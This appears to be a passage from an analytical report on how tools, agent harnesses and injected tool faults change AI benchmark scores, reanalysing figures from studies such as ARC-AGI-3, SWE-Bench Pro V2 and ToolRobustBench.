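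The four cells also show how strong the evidence for a net gain is. On a 100-item test, a gain of 10 points could mean 10 items gained and none lost, or 20 gained and 10 lost. If tools made no difference, each changed item would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 0 would then occur about 0.2 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about 10 per cent of the time. The first result is therefore strong evidence that tools help, while the second is weak evidence.

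### How tools can lower a score

In some experiments, the losses from adding tools far outnumber the gains. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with and without a calculator on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic problems. Each problem appeared in its original form and in four versions with distracting or reworded text. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.7 per cent by reasoning in ordinary text and 76.6 per cent with the calculator. For the very small Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 85.4 to 52.1 per cent.

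The published counts allow the paired outcomes for GPT-4.1-mini to be reconstructed. Out of 2,500 problems, counting each version separately, 55 answers changed from wrong to right in the calculator condition and 408 changed from right to wrong.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, all three models lost even more accuracy on the original problems than on those with distracting text. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 93.2 to 75.4 per cent on the original problems. This suggests that the distractions were not the main cause of the drop, although the paper presents it as a failure under distracting text.

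To find out where the loss came from, they added the parts of tool use one at a time:

| Condition for GPT-4.1-mini | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, no tools | 90.72% | |
| Prompt in tool-calling format, still no tools | 86.76% | −3.96 |
| Tool calls allowed, but a dummy tool answers them | 48.84% | −37.92 |
| Working calculator | 76.60% | +27.76 |

They attribute the 38-point fall in the third row to the tool-calling procedure and the 28-point rise in the fourth to real calculation. This split is questionable, because a model that asks for a calculation and gets nothing useful back is worse off than one that never asked. The fall therefore includes the harm done by a broken tool, and part of the rise comes from removing that harm. The net loss of about 10 points is more informative than either change alone.

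The choice of comparison also affects how useful the tool appears. The working calculator helped on 780 problems compared with the dummy tool, but GPT-4.1-mini had solved 744 of those by ordinary reasoning, so only 36 needed the calculator.

These models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and the problems are easy for them without help, so a calculator can do little to improve their scores. On HotpotQA, where the agent has to search for and combine evidence, GPT-4.1-mini lost only 0.6 points with tools. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that stronger models benefit from tools when the questions are hard. The arithmetic results show that even an accurate tool can lower an agent's score.

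Tools may also only confirm an answer that the model already has. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that was asked what a glove in a photograph was made of and wrote code that only reloaded the photograph and displayed it. A text-only model answered correctly without code. Guo and colleagues had another model label what each tool call contributed, and checked 40 per cent of the labels by hand. For DeepEyesV2, redundant confirmation was the most common label on both charts (57 per cent of calls) and reading text in images (64 per cent). Even among items where a call supplied new and correct information that DeepEyesV2 used, the agent could answer 60 per cent without tools.

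Su and colleagues also saw models use tools to verify their own reasoning, and found that runs that used more compute tended to be correct less often. Hard questions probably lead to both more tool calls and more mistakes, so this finding doesn't show that the extra calls caused the errors.

An experiment that removed some tool calls gives stronger evidence that many are unnecessary. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 test environments containing both tasks that need a tool and tasks that don't. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity, before it wrote anything, whether it would need a tool. Steering the models with these predictions cut tool calls by 38 per cent and reduced accuracy by only 1.7 per cent. Successful tool calls in a transcript are therefore weak evidence that the agent needed them.

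### What else changes when the tools go

Taking tools away usually changes other conditions too. The instructions no longer list the tools, and the agent may have less text and fewer steps to work with. DISSECT's results suggest that the model may also become more willing to answer.

Sometimes the whole harness changes along with the tools. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that on GDP.pdf, a test about long professional documents, Fable 5 passed 29.8 per cent without tools, 72.7 per cent with an internal harness and 87.6 per cent with Python tools. The pass rate had already risen 42.9 points with the internal harness, so someone who saw only the first and last figures might wrongly credit Python with the full 57.8-point gain.

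Evaluators can vary some of these factors separately. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, compares direct answers with those of tool-using agents. It also varies an agent's access to tools and the number of messages it may exchange. If an agent without tools improves when it gets more messages, part of the gain that appears to come from tools may come from the extra messages.

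Another approach keeps the model's tool requests and removes only the results. When Guo and colleagues replaced each result with an empty placeholder, DeepEyesV2 had the same outcome, right or wrong, as the full agent on 90.0 per cent of questions about real-world scenes. When they forbade tools altogether, it matched the full agent on only 82.9 per cent. So part of the apparent effect of using tools came from writing the request, whatever the tool returned. Thyme's outcomes, by contrast, stayed slightly closer to the full agent's when it kept the results and lost the requests.

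Even perfectly matched tests with and without tools could not separate tool-interface errors from orchestration errors. A model that answers directly makes no tool calls and has few steps to organise, so taking away the tools eliminates both sources of error. Systems 1 and 2 in the invented example would still look identical.

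## Experiments that run the same model in different harnesses

An evaluator can also keep the tools and change the software around them. When one model attempts the same items in two harnesses, its knowledge is the same in both, so a difference in score comes from the harness or from chance. The difference varies widely. GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points on a set of puzzle games when its harness changed, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had scores within about a point of each other in three coding harnesses.

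### Memory in puzzle games

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what changes. The games require almost no factual knowledge, and people can solve all of them. An agent's score depends on how few actions it takes compared with human players.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, officially scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

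OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning in the context between actions. Compaction replaces a history that has grown too long with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. (The official 7.8 per cent comes from a separate, semi-private set of games, so it is not the "before" figure here.)

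OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 25-point gain. But both control what earlier information is available to the model, so this comparison isolates orchestration better than most harness swaps do.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison for a later model on the semi-private games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories.

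| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | +35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | +39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | +45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | +59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | +80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | +61.5 |

The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different reasoning efforts, but this matters little here because the gap only shrinks from 37 to 36 points when both use maximum effort. Reasoning effort mattered much more in the Standard harness, where Astra's score varied by 45 points and was higher with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, Astra lost only about three points when it did no extra reasoning.

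The better results also cost less. At maximum effort, the run with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the Standard run, presumably because a model that retains the rules doesn't have to work them out again.

Comparisons that mix the two harnesses exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, which the outlet had also published, set Astra's 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. That is an improvement of 92 points. With both models in the Standard harness, the improvement is 55 points, which is still very large. The other 37 points came from changing the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement also gives the 99.9 per cent score in its opening summary without naming the harness.

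A harness that doesn't keep a model's earlier reasoning can make the model look unintelligent. When OpenAI's staff read Sol's attempts, they saw it spend a long time on each action and make little progress. In a transcript, that looks like weak reasoning. Only an inspection of the harness showed that the model's earlier reasoning was missing.

Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses gives the one correct score. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage its own notes. Astra's low Standard score is therefore evidence that it is weak at deciding what to write down, not that it can't work out the rules of a game.

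### Three near-tied models in three harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 results compare harnesses for one company's models. To compare the harness's effect with the model's, an evaluator has to run several models in several harnesses. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues did this with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each model-harness combination twice.

The minimal harness adds every step to the history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness summarises old steps, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, explains errors and retries failed calls. The full harness also makes the agent check its work after each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

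| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |
| **Range across models** | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

To summarise the table, they calculated the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of each model's three scores, which averaged 18.48 across the models. The variance of the three scores within each harness averaged 2.37. The first figure is 7.8 times the second, so on these tasks the harness mattered far more than the model.

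That ratio depends heavily on the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three that were almost tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, so the variance between models was bound to be small. If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every harness and responded to the harnesses similarly, the variance between models would have risen to about 77, and the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to about 0.24. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability, and say the ratio is not universal.

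They also report ranking reversals. In six of their nine comparisons, each between two models in two harnesses, the leading model changed with the harness. But three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one run out of 200. Six is also the most that a table of this size allows. If the models were equally good and chance alone ordered them in each harness, all six would appear about 47 per cent of the time. The count is therefore weak evidence that different models suit different harnesses.

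Sampling error is another reason for caution. A score near 57 per cent from 200 independent runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the error is larger when the runs are two attempts at each of 100 tasks. Most of the gaps between models are close to 3.5 points or smaller. Using the same tasks for every model makes comparisons somewhat more precise, because a hard set lowers every score, but a gap of two or three points is still unreliable.

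The effect of the harnesses is more convincing. All three models improved at each stage from the minimal harness to the full one, and no score changed by more than one point between the two runs. The transcripts suggest that scores were lower in the minimal harness because the agent often found a plausible repair but then ran out of its 50 steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and ineffective tests before the agent submitted.

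This design still can't separate the effect of the tool interface from that of orchestration, because the improved harness changed the tool descriptions and error messages along with the memory and retry rules. It couldn't distinguish Systems 1 and 2 in the invented example, since a harness that repaired both components would raise either system to 80 per cent.

### Coding benchmarks with smaller harness effects

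A larger experiment seems to contradict these results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks of a repaired coding benchmark, once in each of three harnesses. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

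| | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Kimi K3 scored 1.7 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, which was the only statistically significant difference between harnesses for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The harness mattered more for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Inkling solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi, a split far too uneven to attribute to chance.

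Dan and colleagues also divided up the variance in the individual outcomes, counting each run as 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it failed:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Harness | 0.29% |
| Interaction of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Remaining variation between runs and tasks | 65.0% |

The harness's small share can't be compared directly with Yunbei Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 7.8, because the two figures are on different scales. Individual outcomes vary mostly because some tasks are harder than others and because runs differ by chance. Averaging over a hundred tasks removes most of that variation, and the ratio compares only the averages.

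Both experiments can be compared by the share of variance in outcomes that the harness and the model each explain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the full harness averaged ten points more than the minimal one. If each run is scored as 1 or 0, the harness explains only about 0.7 per cent of the variance and the model about 0.02 per cent. A harness effect large enough to reorder a leaderboard can therefore account for less than one per cent of the variance. The harness's share differs between the two experiments by a factor of two or three, and the model's by a factor of more than 100.

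The ratio that was 7.8 for Zhang and colleagues is about 0.22 for the scores of Dan and colleagues. Leaving out Inkling, so that only the two closest models remain, raises it to about 0.8. So the choice of models alone can change the ratio nearly fourfold within one experiment.

Other coding comparisons have found modest effects on success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

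The harness also changed how the agents failed. In Goose, most failures were reasoning errors. In OpenHands, agents tended to fail at verification or run out of turns, and in OpenCode they tended to idle until time ran out. The same patterns appeared with both models, so Vats and Golev attribute them to the harnesses. A "reasoning error" in a failure analysis therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the model, because the same model may fail for a different reason in another harness.

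The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes about half the time. Critics suspected that METR's general-purpose harnesses understated what models could do in commercial products, so METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two kinds of harness.

With Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and repeats. With GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, a more elaborate harness in which copies of the model advise, propose several actions and rate them. To allow for chance, METR recalculated the results many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, about what would be expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat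 Triframe in 14.5 per cent, which favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

These results make it unlikely that METR's harnesses greatly understated the models' ability, but they don't prove that the harnesses are equal. The commercial products are designed for a person who checks in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. METR made only small changes to adapt the products to its tests, and thinks that better prompts could have moderately improved their performance. It also capped the agents' tokens, but quadrupling the cap for Claude Code barely changed the result.

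### Larger gaps and unstable rankings

Switching harness does not always have a small effect, even in coding. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) reports that it changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Yonghong Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, a benchmark where an agent serves a customer played by another language model. Changing only the harness shifted one model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. The paper's main experiment, on the data-collection benchmark ComtradeBench, transfers decisions from the harness to the model.

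The harness explained 2.9 per cent of the variance and the model 0.8 per cent, whereas on SWE-Bench Pro V2 the model explained more than the harness. But each combination covered only 15 tasks, attempted once each, so 0.267 is four tasks. Yonghong Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences and say that chance variation was about as large as the gaps. The comparison shows that a leaderboard could change with the harness, but it is too small to establish that this leaderboard does.

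*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that the earlier studies that swap whole harnesses ran each combination of model and harness only once or twice. It also cites the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Part of that difference arises because more models than harnesses were compared. If the scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, twelve scores would still cover a range about 1.4 times as wide as five, on average.

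Switching harnesses can also accidentally change how the evaluator reaches the model. Harnesses send requests through different programming interfaces, and Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through a standard one. Companies that host the same open-weight model also differ, and some cut responses short or return errors that the evaluator may count as failures. If the connection changes along with the harness, an evaluator could mistake such faults for an effect of the harness.

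### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how close in ability the compared models are. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues compared models with nearly equal scores, so even a moderate harness effect was larger than the gaps between models. Shi and colleagues compared models ranging from very small to leading. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found that the range across their eight models was 5.2 times as wide as the range across their four harnesses. Both results can be correct, so a buyer choosing between two leading models may gain more from improving the harness, while a buyer choosing between a small model and a leading one will usually gain more from the better model.

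The harnesses also differ more in some experiments than in others. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues removed retries, summaries and checks from their minimal harness, so they measured the combined effect of those features. METR compared complete harnesses that people already use, as did Vats and Golev, and the developers of such products have had time to fix the worst faults. But a simple harness can still work well. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did nearly as well in mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool, as in OpenCode.

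Step limits probably explain some of that difference. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues stopped each agent after 50 steps, so a harness that wasted steps caused failures. Dan and colleagues set a 50-minute limit but no step limit, so wasted steps could raise the cost instead. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, with similar success rates in both. A harness's efficiency may therefore affect the pass rate when limits are tight, but only the cost when they are generous.

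How much memory matters depends on the task. In ARC-AGI-3, what the agent has learned about a game exists mainly in its reasoning and notes, so if the harness deletes them, the agent has to experiment again. A coding agent leaves much of its progress in files, and it can reread the code or rerun the tests. Dan and colleagues also gave their models a million tokens of context, so the harnesses would seldom have had to discard anything. The same kind of change could therefore plausibly raise the score by 36 points in a puzzle game and by almost nothing in a coding task, although nobody has yet tested memory settings on both in one experiment.

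Weaker models may depend more on their harness. Inkling's results fit that pattern, and Epoch AI draws the same conclusion. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran a broader test of ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. When it counted results that earned at least 80 per cent of the credit, models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The pattern disappeared when it counted only results that earned full credit (+0.16). With only ten models, even the stronger correlation is uncertain.

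Some models also suit particular harnesses, which statisticians call an interaction. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that one harness raised some models' scores and lowered others'. *Harness-Bench* measures an interaction by comparing a model's score in a harness with the score predicted from the model's average and the harness's average. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.6 points higher than predicted in the Goose harness, but leaving another model, Qwen3.8, out of the calculation reduced that surplus to 1.9 points. Whether a model appears to suit a harness therefore always depends on the other models in the test.

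### A harness can lower a knowledge score

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides evidence that harnesses can affect accuracy on knowledge-heavy items as well as tool-heavy ones, so accuracy on knowledge-heavy items may not be a direct measure of the model. Gringras tested six models on several benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses. One benchmark, TruthfulQA, contains 817 multiple-choice questions about facts, many of which invite common misconceptions. The models had no access to outside information, so they had to answer from their own knowledge.

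| How the model received the question | Correct on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Directly | 83.5% |
| ReAct loop with simple local tools | 84.4% |
| A second copy of the model criticises the answer | 87.6% |
| Map-reduce | 64.2% |

In the map-reduce harness, the model first divides the question into smaller ones. Separate calls to the same model, known as workers, answer these without seeing the original question. A final call receives the original question and the workers' answers, and chooses an option. Scores fell by 19 points with this harness and rose by four with the critic, so the "knowledge" score for the same models on the same test ranged over 23 points depending on the harness.

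A likely reason is that the workers rarely saw the answer options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs across several benchmarks, 75 of the original prompts contained recognisable markers of answer options. No first worker received these markers, and only a handful of later workers did. A worker that doesn't know the options may answer a slightly different question, and the final call then has to match that answer to one of the options.

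Gringras tested this explanation by giving the options back to the workers. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA and 100 from BBQ, a benchmark about social bias, so its results don't isolate the loss on factual questions.

| Correct or safe answers out of 200 | Directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
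| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered almost all of the loss for Opus, less than half for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Missing options therefore explain much of the loss but not all. The restored version also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction alone may have helped. Longer reasoning does not seem to have caused the loss. Asking the models to reason at length without dividing the question changed their accuracy by −0.4 to +5.5 points on a similar mix of questions.

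Few developers would choose map-reduce for a short factual question, and these models are old by late 2026. The size of the loss therefore matters less than the fact that accuracy on knowledge-heavy items (K) fell while the models' knowledge (k) stayed the same. An evaluator who saw only the 64.2 per cent would underestimate what the models knew.

Gringras also tested the models' knowledge with 500 two-answer questions about AI systems, such as whether a model uses a particular mechanism, and no harness significantly lowered their scores. A worker can often infer the options of a yes-or-no question from its wording, which may be why removing them did little harm.

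## Experiments that disturb the tool interface

Swapping a harness usually changes both the tool interface and the orchestration. To study the interface separately, researchers keep the model, the task and the rest of the harness fixed and introduce one fault, a method called fault injection. For the Danish branch item, they could rename the argument `fiscal_year`, make the database return an outdated figure, or let the query time out. The drop from the undisturbed score measures how much that fault hurts the agent's performance.

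*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software that runs an agent twice and keeps the two runs as similar as possible. The first run uses the real tools and records every response. The second introduces a fault in a tool response, replays the recorded responses for matching calls, and contacts the live tools only after the agent has taken a different path. Out of 120 scenarios, the best of five agents passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. Crashes were rare, and the agents more often used a wrong result with confidence.

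Fault injection measures tool-interface robustness, but it doesn't explain why an agent fails its ordinary tasks. In the invented example, system 1 has a faulty interface and system 2 a sound one, but both might lose 20 points if someone renamed a tool. To find out how many existing failures come from the interface, an evaluator has to repair it.

### Four kinds of disturbance

For *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) wrote 40 small local tools, such as a unit converter and a route planner, which always return the same output for the same arguments. They sampled 16 for their main experiment and gave seven models tasks that each need a single tool call. The models attempted the tasks without any disturbance and with 14 types of disturbance, each at light, medium and heavy severity, which produced 15,456 records.

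| What they disturbed | Examples | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | A weather tool has an obscure code name; two tools look alike | 91.8% |
| The user's request | A vague quantity; a distracting second goal | 77.3% |
| Runtime | A timeout after part of the result; an unclear error | 68.8% |
| Returned data | Missing fields; outdated values; competing answers | 45.5% |

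The models handled unfamiliar tool names much better than bad data. However, some of these losses come from outside the tool interface. A confusing request tests whether the model can interpret what the user means, which is part of model knowledge. In the runtime tests, the model also has to select whether to retry, which is part of orchestration.

Models with the same undisturbed score could respond very differently to faults:

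| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-plus | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Names and descriptions | 96.8% | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| User's request | 78.5% | 80.2% | 78.1% |
| Runtime | 74.5% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Returned data | 56.8% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| **Average of the four disturbances** | **76.6%** | **70.6%** | **71.2%** |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen-plus both scored perfectly without disturbances, but their scores were 19 points apart when tools returned faulty data. A single robustness score can hide such differences, just as aggregate accuracy does. GPT-5.4-mini ranks above Qwen-plus on average, although Qwen-plus did better on three of the four kinds of disturbance. If faulty returned data counted for 20 per cent of the average instead of 25, and the other three kinds shared the rest equally, Qwen-plus would rank above GPT-5.4-mini.

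Weights could reflect how often each fault occurs in practice. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, classified 57,240 discussions from public software projects that provide tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. About 70 per cent of the reported failures were explicit errors, and about 18 per cent were wrong or malformed results. But people can report only the faults they notice, so these discussions probably understate how often tools return plausible but wrong data.

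The size of a drop also depends on which undisturbed score is the baseline. DeepSeek-v4-flash averaged 92.7 per cent over all its undisturbed runs, but only 75.0 per cent in those that accompanied the returned-data tests. With faulty data it scored 31.9 per cent, which is 61 points below the first baseline and 43 below the second. Zheng and colleagues use the first, which probably exaggerates how much faulty data harmed this model.

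### Tracing an error to its source

Knowing which fault the researchers injected doesn't reveal where the model went wrong. If a confusing tool name makes the model choose the wrong tool, its arguments will probably be wrong too, and a grader may report only the wrong arguments.

An earlier benchmark, *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024), dealt with this by scoring each tool call in stages. A model could earn credit for a stage only if it had also passed the stages before it. *RoTBench* gave models 105 user queries with clean tool names and parameters, and then with misspelled, reversed, meaningless or swapped ones. The harshest condition disturbed both tool names and parameters.

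| GPT-4 | Clean | Harshest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tool | 80.0% | 58.1% |
| Also identified the right parameters | 52.4% | 39.0% |
| Also filled them in correctly | 40.0% | 30.5% |

Dividing each row by the one above gives the success rate among tasks that passed the previous stage. When GPT-4 chose the right tool, it identified the right parameters 65 per cent of the time in the clean condition and 67 per cent in the harshest one. When it also identified the right parameters, it filled them in correctly 76 and 78 per cent of the time, respectively. Almost all the loss therefore came from choosing the wrong tool, unless the tasks on which it chose the right tool were also the easier ones. People's tool selection fell much less under the same disturbance, from 88.6 to 85.7 per cent.

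Zheng and colleagues wrote a program that traces an error back to its source. It checks in a fixed order whether the model made a call, used a valid format, chose the right tool, supplied the required arguments with the right values, and reached the right result. It then compares the visible error with the errors the injected fault could cause, and attributes the failure to the earliest stage that fits. The visible error differed from the attributed source in 35 per cent of failures with disturbed names and descriptions, 64 per cent with runtime faults, and 0.3 per cent with faulty data.

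This procedure relies on knowing which fault the researchers injected. For an ordinary failure, people or models have to infer the source from the transcript.

To check the attributions, Zheng and colleagues took 98 failures and asked whether correcting the attributed error would have produced a pass.

| Type of failure | Failures | Passes after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| A single error | 48 | 48 |
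| One error that caused others | 28 | 23 |
| Several independent errors | 22 | 0 |
| **All** | **98** | **71** |

The overall rate of 72 per cent is less informative than it looks, because correcting the only error in a run always produces a pass and correcting one of several independent errors never does. The useful evidence is in the middle row, where the program had to distinguish a cause from its consequences and succeeded in 23 of 28 cases. The correction turned none of the runtime failures into passes, because those depend on a second decision the model makes after the call.

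Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the attributions could guide a repair. GPT-5.4-mini passed 21 of 30 tasks with disturbed tool names and descriptions. Because the program attributed such failures to tool selection, the researchers added a clear alias next to each disturbed name, and the model then passed all 30. On 30 tasks with disturbed user requests, the visible errors were often wrong arguments, but the program again traced many of them to tool selection. The model passed 21 of these tasks both before and after it was told to reason step by step about the arguments.

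Both results fit the attributions. But the aliases restored much of the information that the disturbance had removed, so they were likely to help even if the attributions were wrong. A stronger test would also have included a fix for tool selection on the disturbed requests, to see whether it worked where the advice about arguments had failed.

### Combined faults

Real tools can fail in more than one way at once. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of disturbances, such as similar-looking tools together with competing answers in the returned data.

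| Severity | Harder fault alone | Both faults together |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 62.1% | 44.8% |
| Heavy | 29.2% | 20.0% |

Two faults would normally do more damage than one even if neither made the other worse. A fairer comparison multiplies the success rates for the separate faults, as in the product k × i × o. The published averages imply that the models passed about 89 per cent of tasks with the milder fault at medium severity, so independent faults would leave a success rate of about 0.62 × 0.89, or 55 per cent. The actual rate was ten points lower, which suggests that the faults aggravated each other. At heavy severity the same calculation predicts 21 per cent, almost exactly the observed rate. (These are rough estimates, because they multiply averages over different models and pairs.)

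Agents scored higher under two combinations of faults than under the harder fault alone. The gain was 11 points for vague tool descriptions with a distracting request at heavy severity, and 8 points for an underspecified request with an unstable runtime at medium severity. Zheng and colleagues don't regard these as real improvements. A second fault can make it more obvious that something is wrong, and scores already near zero have little room to fall.

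### Whether a disturbed task can still be solved

Failing a task isn't evidence of poor robustness if the fault removed the information needed for the answer. This objection matters most for the tests in which Zheng and colleagues deleted part of the returned data, where models succeeded only 14 per cent of the time. They therefore had a person check 60 of these tasks to judge whether the answer could still be recovered from the data.

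| Severity | Fully or partly recoverable, according to the person | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 | 23 of 48 |
| Medium | 14 of 20 | 25 of 48 |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 | 1 of 48 |

At light severity the models clearly missed answers that a person could recover. At heavy severity the check gives little support to the benchmark. The person found nothing to recover in 13 of 20 tasks. The count of seven also includes any tasks that were only partly recoverable, while the grader required the complete result. A model that correctly reported that the data was insufficient would have failed. (The models did also have the original request and some other context, so the person's task may have been slightly harder.)

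The broader finding holds without these tasks. Leaving out the deleted-data tests raises average success with faulty returned data from 45.5 to about 56 per cent, still the lowest of the four kinds of disturbance. However, Zheng and colleagues did not run the same human check on the other disturbances.

In longer tasks, an agent's ability to detect a fault may depend on what it chooses to check. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used only faults that an agent could discover before relying on the false information. In one test, an airline's booking tool reported a successful change but left the reservation unchanged. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen evidence against it in only 17 of those runs. In the other 84, they had not rechecked the reservation in time.

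Those 84 runs could be evidence of poor tool-interface robustness, because a false message misled the agent, or of poor orchestration, because the agent skipped a check. The interface also influenced whether agents checked. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76.

### Call formats and tool descriptions

Even a working interface can affect a score. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on the same 309 items from version 4 of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. In one condition the models wrote each call in JSON, a structured format of names and values. In the other they wrote a short Python script that made the calls.

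| | JSON | Python | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | +10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 |
| Average of 14 models | 78.6% | 77.0% | −1.6 |

GPT-5.4-mini led GPT-5.6 Sol by 7 points with JSON but trailed it by 28 with Python. The average across models hardly changed because gains for some offset large losses for others, so it doesn't show how much the format affected individual models.

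GPT-5.4-mini's score collapsed because, in scripts of more than one line, it wrote the characters `\n`, which stand for a line break, where Python needs a real one. Each such script failed with a syntax error, and the item scored zero. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 made the same mistake, although the instructions warned against it. The smaller and older GPT-5-nano did not, so the problem doesn't simply reflect general ability.

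Patel and colleagues measured whether a model could write the right call, but not whether it could use the result, because the tools only return the arguments they receive. The Python version also changed more than the call format, since it presented the tools as source code in the instructions. Most scores have margins of error of about 4 to 5 points, so the smaller differences between models are unreliable.

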